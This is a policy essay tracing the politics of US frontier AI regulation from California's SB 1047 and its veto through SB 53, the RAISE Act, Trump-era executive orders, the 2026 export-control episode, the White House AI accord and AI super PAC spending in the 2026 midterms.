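Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* (2024). Eight other House Democrats from California, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August asking him to veto the bill if it passed.

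Hinton and Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Hinton as wanting "legislation with real teeth". In the same release, Wiener called the bill "light touch" and said it wrote into law commitments that the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. In September, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter supporting the bill.

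Anthropic changed its position after the bill was amended. In a letter of 23 July, it had asked lawmakers to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, instead of enforcing rules before any harm. Wiener said his amendments took the company's concerns into account. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance". He said they did little for universities and open-source developers, and the bill did keep most of its rules on modified copies.

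### What the polls asked

Rival polls gave opposite results because they described the bill differently. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that support among Californians rose from about 59% in July to 70% in late August. Its last question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they "did not take appropriate precautions".

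A California Chamber of Commerce poll found 28% in favour of the bill and 46% against. In its question, the Chamber told respondents that a new state agency would "determine how AI models can be developed", that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for failing to carry out the orders of "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. Only the developer of a covered model could have faced a fine that large for breaching the safety duties, and small startups don't spend $100 million on a model.

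A YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, a sponsor of the bill, found that 78% of registered voters nationwide supported it. The question described the safety tests fairly accurately but mentioned no costs or objections. Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollsters told them, so the polls are better evidence of support for the idea of safety tests than for this bill.

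### The votes and the veto

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, though early reports put the vote at 41 to 9. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the Republicans Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis among the final yes votes. The Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9 on 29 August.

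Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that the state had no role in solving it. His stated objections concerned the bill's design and were therefore quite different from the accelerationists'.

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was right about its scope. Biden had set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, and Wiener's bill had no equivalent. Newsom's objection was a reason to cover more models, which the bill's industry opponents would have liked even less.

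He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. This was misleading, because the safety duties fell on the model's developer and concerned critical harms. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill.

Finally, Newsom wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. His objection had some merit, because nobody had shown that danger begins at a training cost of $100 million. But the bill provided for yearly updates to the compute thresholds and required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, whose work Newsom praised in his veto message.

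Newsom described the Board of Frontier Models as a body that would "oversee the development of these models", but the board in the final bill had a smaller role. His phrase also appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzed the March draft, before Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division.

Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of "massive corporations" and noted that one of Newsom's criticisms was that the bill did not go far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have taken a two-thirds vote in each house. In the 80-member Assembly, that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

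### The laws that followed

Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called it the country's first frontier AI safety law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. She signed the rewritten version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

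| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Almost the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Yes, and it must meet a standard of reasonable care | Yes, but the developer chooses the measures | Yes, but the developer chooses the measures |
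| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None in Davis Wright Tremaine's summary |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

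The biggest difference is who decides what counts as safe enough. SB 1047 would have let a court find a developer's precautions inadequate, while SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it but sets no minimum for what the framework must achieve. SB 53 also leaves out the shutdown rule and the duties for modified copies, so it avoids most of the dispute over open-weight models.

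SB 53 also requires reports of fewer incidents. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. But SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which SB 1047 would not have required.

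Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 also casts doubt on his main objection to SB 1047. The new law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and imposes its main duties only on the richest companies, so it leaves out small specialised models too. SB 53 mainly differs in dropping the requirements that developers meet a legal standard of safety and pay for audits. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing from $100 million to $1 million.

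New York's law went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated both down. New York kept the shorter reporting deadline and a new oversight office that can write rules and that large developers will help pay for. California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. Under that law, a state agency will designate independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems.

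Wiener won Pelosi's seat in Congress in November 2026, defeating Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Pelosi leaves the seat in January (Torrez and Seldon, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, 2026).

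## What happened to AI safety policy after the election

Trump kept his promise on the day he took office, 20 January 2025, by rescinding Biden's AI order along with dozens of Biden's other directives. On 23 January he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which imposed no duties on developers. It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The advisers also had to review agencies' actions under Biden's order so that agencies could suspend, revise or cancel any that conflicted with the new aim.

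| Part of Biden's programme | In 2025 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | Abolished on 20 January | No general federal duty, though a White House task force tells companies to report incidents |
| Safety testing | Continued by voluntary agreement | Voluntary early access for officials; six companies have promised to hire auditors |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June | Keeps its new name and has no statutory power over companies |
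| Civil rights guidance | Mostly abandoned | Not restored |

The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent quarterly reporting rule in September 2024, but Biden left office before the department finished it. After the repeal, developers could still share test results voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and both kept working with it under its new name.

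Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, although the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone. Much of its work stayed the same, including tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign models for security flaws and hostile influence.

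The civil rights measures fared worst. On 21 January Trump revoked a 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors, which had been the main basis for the Labor Department's guidance to them on AI in hiring. But agencies kept their chief AI officers. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to keep testing "high-impact" AI systems and to provide human oversight, but it dropped most of Biden's language about equity.

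### Sacks, Vance and the 2025 programme

Trump made Sacks his adviser on AI and crypto, a post usually known as "AI czar". *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the approach Sacks helped to build as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses him of steering policy to benefit industry. Sacks was still a venture capitalist and had a financial interest in light regulation, but he had also argued for it before his appointment.

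Vance presented the programme abroad at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also repeated the Little Tech argument, warning governments to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

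Trump's advisers published their AI Action Plan on 23 July. Most of its 90 or so proposals concerned deregulation, data centres, energy and exports, but it also contained a good deal of safety work:

- a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems and on making them harder to attack;
- evaluations by CAISI, together with developers, of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction;
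- guidance and shared facilities for testing AI systems;
- stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen.

These items cover many of the dangers in Biden's order, so the administration had not dismissed them as imaginary. But the plan required less of companies. If a company found that its new model gave real help in making a pathogen, Biden's rule would have required it to tell the government, while the plan let it decide for itself. A voluntary system works least well for the companies with the most worrying results, because they have the most to lose by sharing them.

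The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. It suggested that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money.

### The fight over state laws

With Biden's order gone, most of the remaining AI rules came from the states. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. Sacks supported the ban. Its defenders argued that startups could not comply with 50 different sets of rules, and that Congress should set one standard. But the bill contained no such standard, so it would have blocked state rules without replacing them.

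Several prominent Republicans objected:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on copying musicians' voices until Congress had passed its own.
- Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri saw the ban as a gift to large technology companies.
- Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill, then said she had not known about the ban and would have voted no. She objected that it violated states' rights.
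- Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led 17 Republican governors in asking Congress to drop it.

Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, agreed with Blackburn on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. In the autumn, Republican leaders tried again and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

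Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so he used indirect pressure. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, were to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI rules except those on child safety, an exemption that met one of Blackburn's objections.

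The White House also lobbied individual legislators. It pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia refused, campaigned against "tech oligarch" money and won his race for the state Senate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act survived Trump's attempts to stop state AI laws, so the strictest American rules for frontier developers at the end of 2026 were state laws.

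### The turn in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find security flaws in software, was the first serious challenge to this approach. By early May 2026 it had alarmed the White House enough for officials to consider overseeing frontier models before their release, Basu reports. The policy then changed in four steps:

1. Officials drew up a plan for a 90-day government review of new models.
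2. Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, objected along with industry leaders. They said three months was an eternity in AI and that China could catch up in the meantime. Trump cut the plan back, and in early June he signed an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.
3. On 12 June, less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July.
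4. OpenAI, at the government's request, at first limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

The objection to a 90-day review had some merit, but the delay would depend on when the review started. If a company already planned to spend 60 days on its own tests, a 90-day review that began at the same time would delay the release by 30 days, and a 30-day review would not delay it.

Export controls are less precise. They let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. A company that sells a model online has customers in many countries and may not know who they all are, which helps explain how an export rule could take a product off the market everywhere.

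Biden's reporting duty was much weaker than these powers. It applied to every developer above a published threshold, and officials could read the results but not stop a release. In June 2026 the government stopped one company from selling two finished products. Trump said in his order that he was not creating a licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concluded that the government had one in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

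Adam Thierer, the free-market analyst who had criticised Biden's order for exceeding what Congress had authorised, also objected to its successor. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he called the vetting of advanced models "not voluntary at all". He worried that companies out of political favour might have to pull models off the global market "late on a Friday afternoon", and he thought the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic".

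Thierer could not prove that motive. But his worry about favouritism applies whenever officials can act against one company without a published standard. In 2024 Andreessen warned that Biden's officials would decide which AI companies could compete. The June 2026 controls gave officials more power to do that than anything in Biden's order did.

Critics of the repeal can fairly call the response to Mythos improvised. If the reporting duty had survived, officials would have had a legal right to Anthropic's test results and more time to decide what to do about them. They might still have turned to export controls, because the government already lacked a proper procedure for stopping a release before Trump's presidency.

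### From "hoax" to accord

The argument started again in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued safety warnings that spread quickly through Washington. Sacks told CBS News "I think this is becoming a panic", and said it was up to developers to make their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), he also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. Coxon's warnings could be correct even if that were true.

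On 14 September Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference run by the *All-In* podcast. Trump told the audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax", and they cheered.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of government approval. Under product liability, a company pays when its defective product hurts someone. This would still constrain AI companies, and it would spare startups the cost of seeking permission. But it works poorly for the worst cases, because no company could pay for a pandemic, and victims might struggle to prove that a particular model had contributed to one.

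Sacks also told the two companies that they could slow down without asking for anything in return. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, so some developers want a rule that binds everyone.

On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. He then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

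By mid-October the task force was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The administration was asking companies for reports again, 21 months after abolishing the ones Biden had required. The new reports cover only what has already gone wrong, while Biden's rule also covered training plans and test results.

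The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

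The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work. SB 1047 would have required an outside audit every year and let the state sue over violations. A company that breaks its pledge under the accord breaks no law, but it risks angering the White House, which may matter a good deal after what happened to Anthropic in June.

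### Who gained from the alliance

The investors of 2024 still had plenty of influence at the end of 2026. Basu reports that Sacks co-chairs the president's science council and that Andreessen is a member. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before joining the government. The White House defends this kind of access. Its spokesman Kush Desai told Axios that Trump hears from many experts. He said that talking to technology leaders, instead of "castigating them" as Biden had, was a major reason America's lead in technology had grown.

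Desai gave no evidence that access had caused the lead, and the leading American companies were already ahead under Biden. The harder question is whether Trump also listens to people with no stake in the industry. In this case, the people who would have faced a 90-day review helped persuade him to shorten it.

Basu calls the partnership between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable", but Ehrett (2026) says in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that a related partnership is over. In early 2025 Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had proposed an alliance between technologists and social conservatives. Technology would help families by making education cheaper and working from home easier. A year later, Ehrett argues, the technologists were getting what they wanted while social conservatives watched online gambling spread and access to abortion pills expand. He thinks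 the two sides have incompatible ideas of what a human being is, and that AI made the conflict impossible to ignore.

Both accounts can be right, because Basu describes the investors' access to Trump and Ehrett describes what other conservatives got from the bargain. The votes against preemption support Ehrett, since Blackburn and Hawley put children and creators ahead of the industry's wishes. But Ehrett probably goes too far in calling the collapse inevitable, because social conservatives did win the exception for child safety and got rid of Biden's equity provisions.

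According to Basu, some people inside AI companies fear that warnings about catastrophic risk will come to sound like opposition to Trump, and that AI safety will become another test of party loyalty.

### The 2026 midterms

Andreessen and Horowitz also each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook to override state laws. That is roughly three times what the two men together had given to help Trump in 2024. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. Fortune (2025) reported that when the network launched in August 2025, its organisers intended it to align with Sacks's position on regulation. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

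Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on 50 races, a little under half of what it had raised, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending tracker. Half of the spending supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million went toward attacking one Democrat, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

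Bores lost the primary in June, even though Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that this was not much of a victory for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates the network supported had won their primaries and only one had lost. But the network mostly backed candidates in seats that were safe in the general election, and a donor who backs likely winners will have a good record even if the money changes nothing. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

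In the general election, the network spent the most backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Newsweek's *Conventional Wisdom* (2026) puts the spending on her at about $2.7 million, while the tracker lists $5.2 million over the whole campaign. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose ads called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

This was not necessarily a verdict on the AI industry. *Accidental winners from the midterm elections* (Quarshie, 2026) reported that Democrats did well almost everywhere that night and took House districts that Trump had carried by double digits. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that they also won a Senate seat in Kansas, which Trump had carried by about 16 points and where AI groups had spent only $81,000. Graham might well have lost without the network's help.

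White found that crypto and AI groups were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Much of the groups' money in those races came from crypto, and some came from AI groups other than Leading the Future. The wave also helped elect candidates whom Public First had supported. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel unseated Gabe Evans, a Republican whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing. Rutinel's win is no better evidence than the groups' losses that voters wanted stricter AI rules.

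The ballot measures are more informative because voters were deciding on a question rather than a party. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures. But those votes concerned local building projects, and someone who dislikes a data centre next door may have no opinion about testing frontier models.
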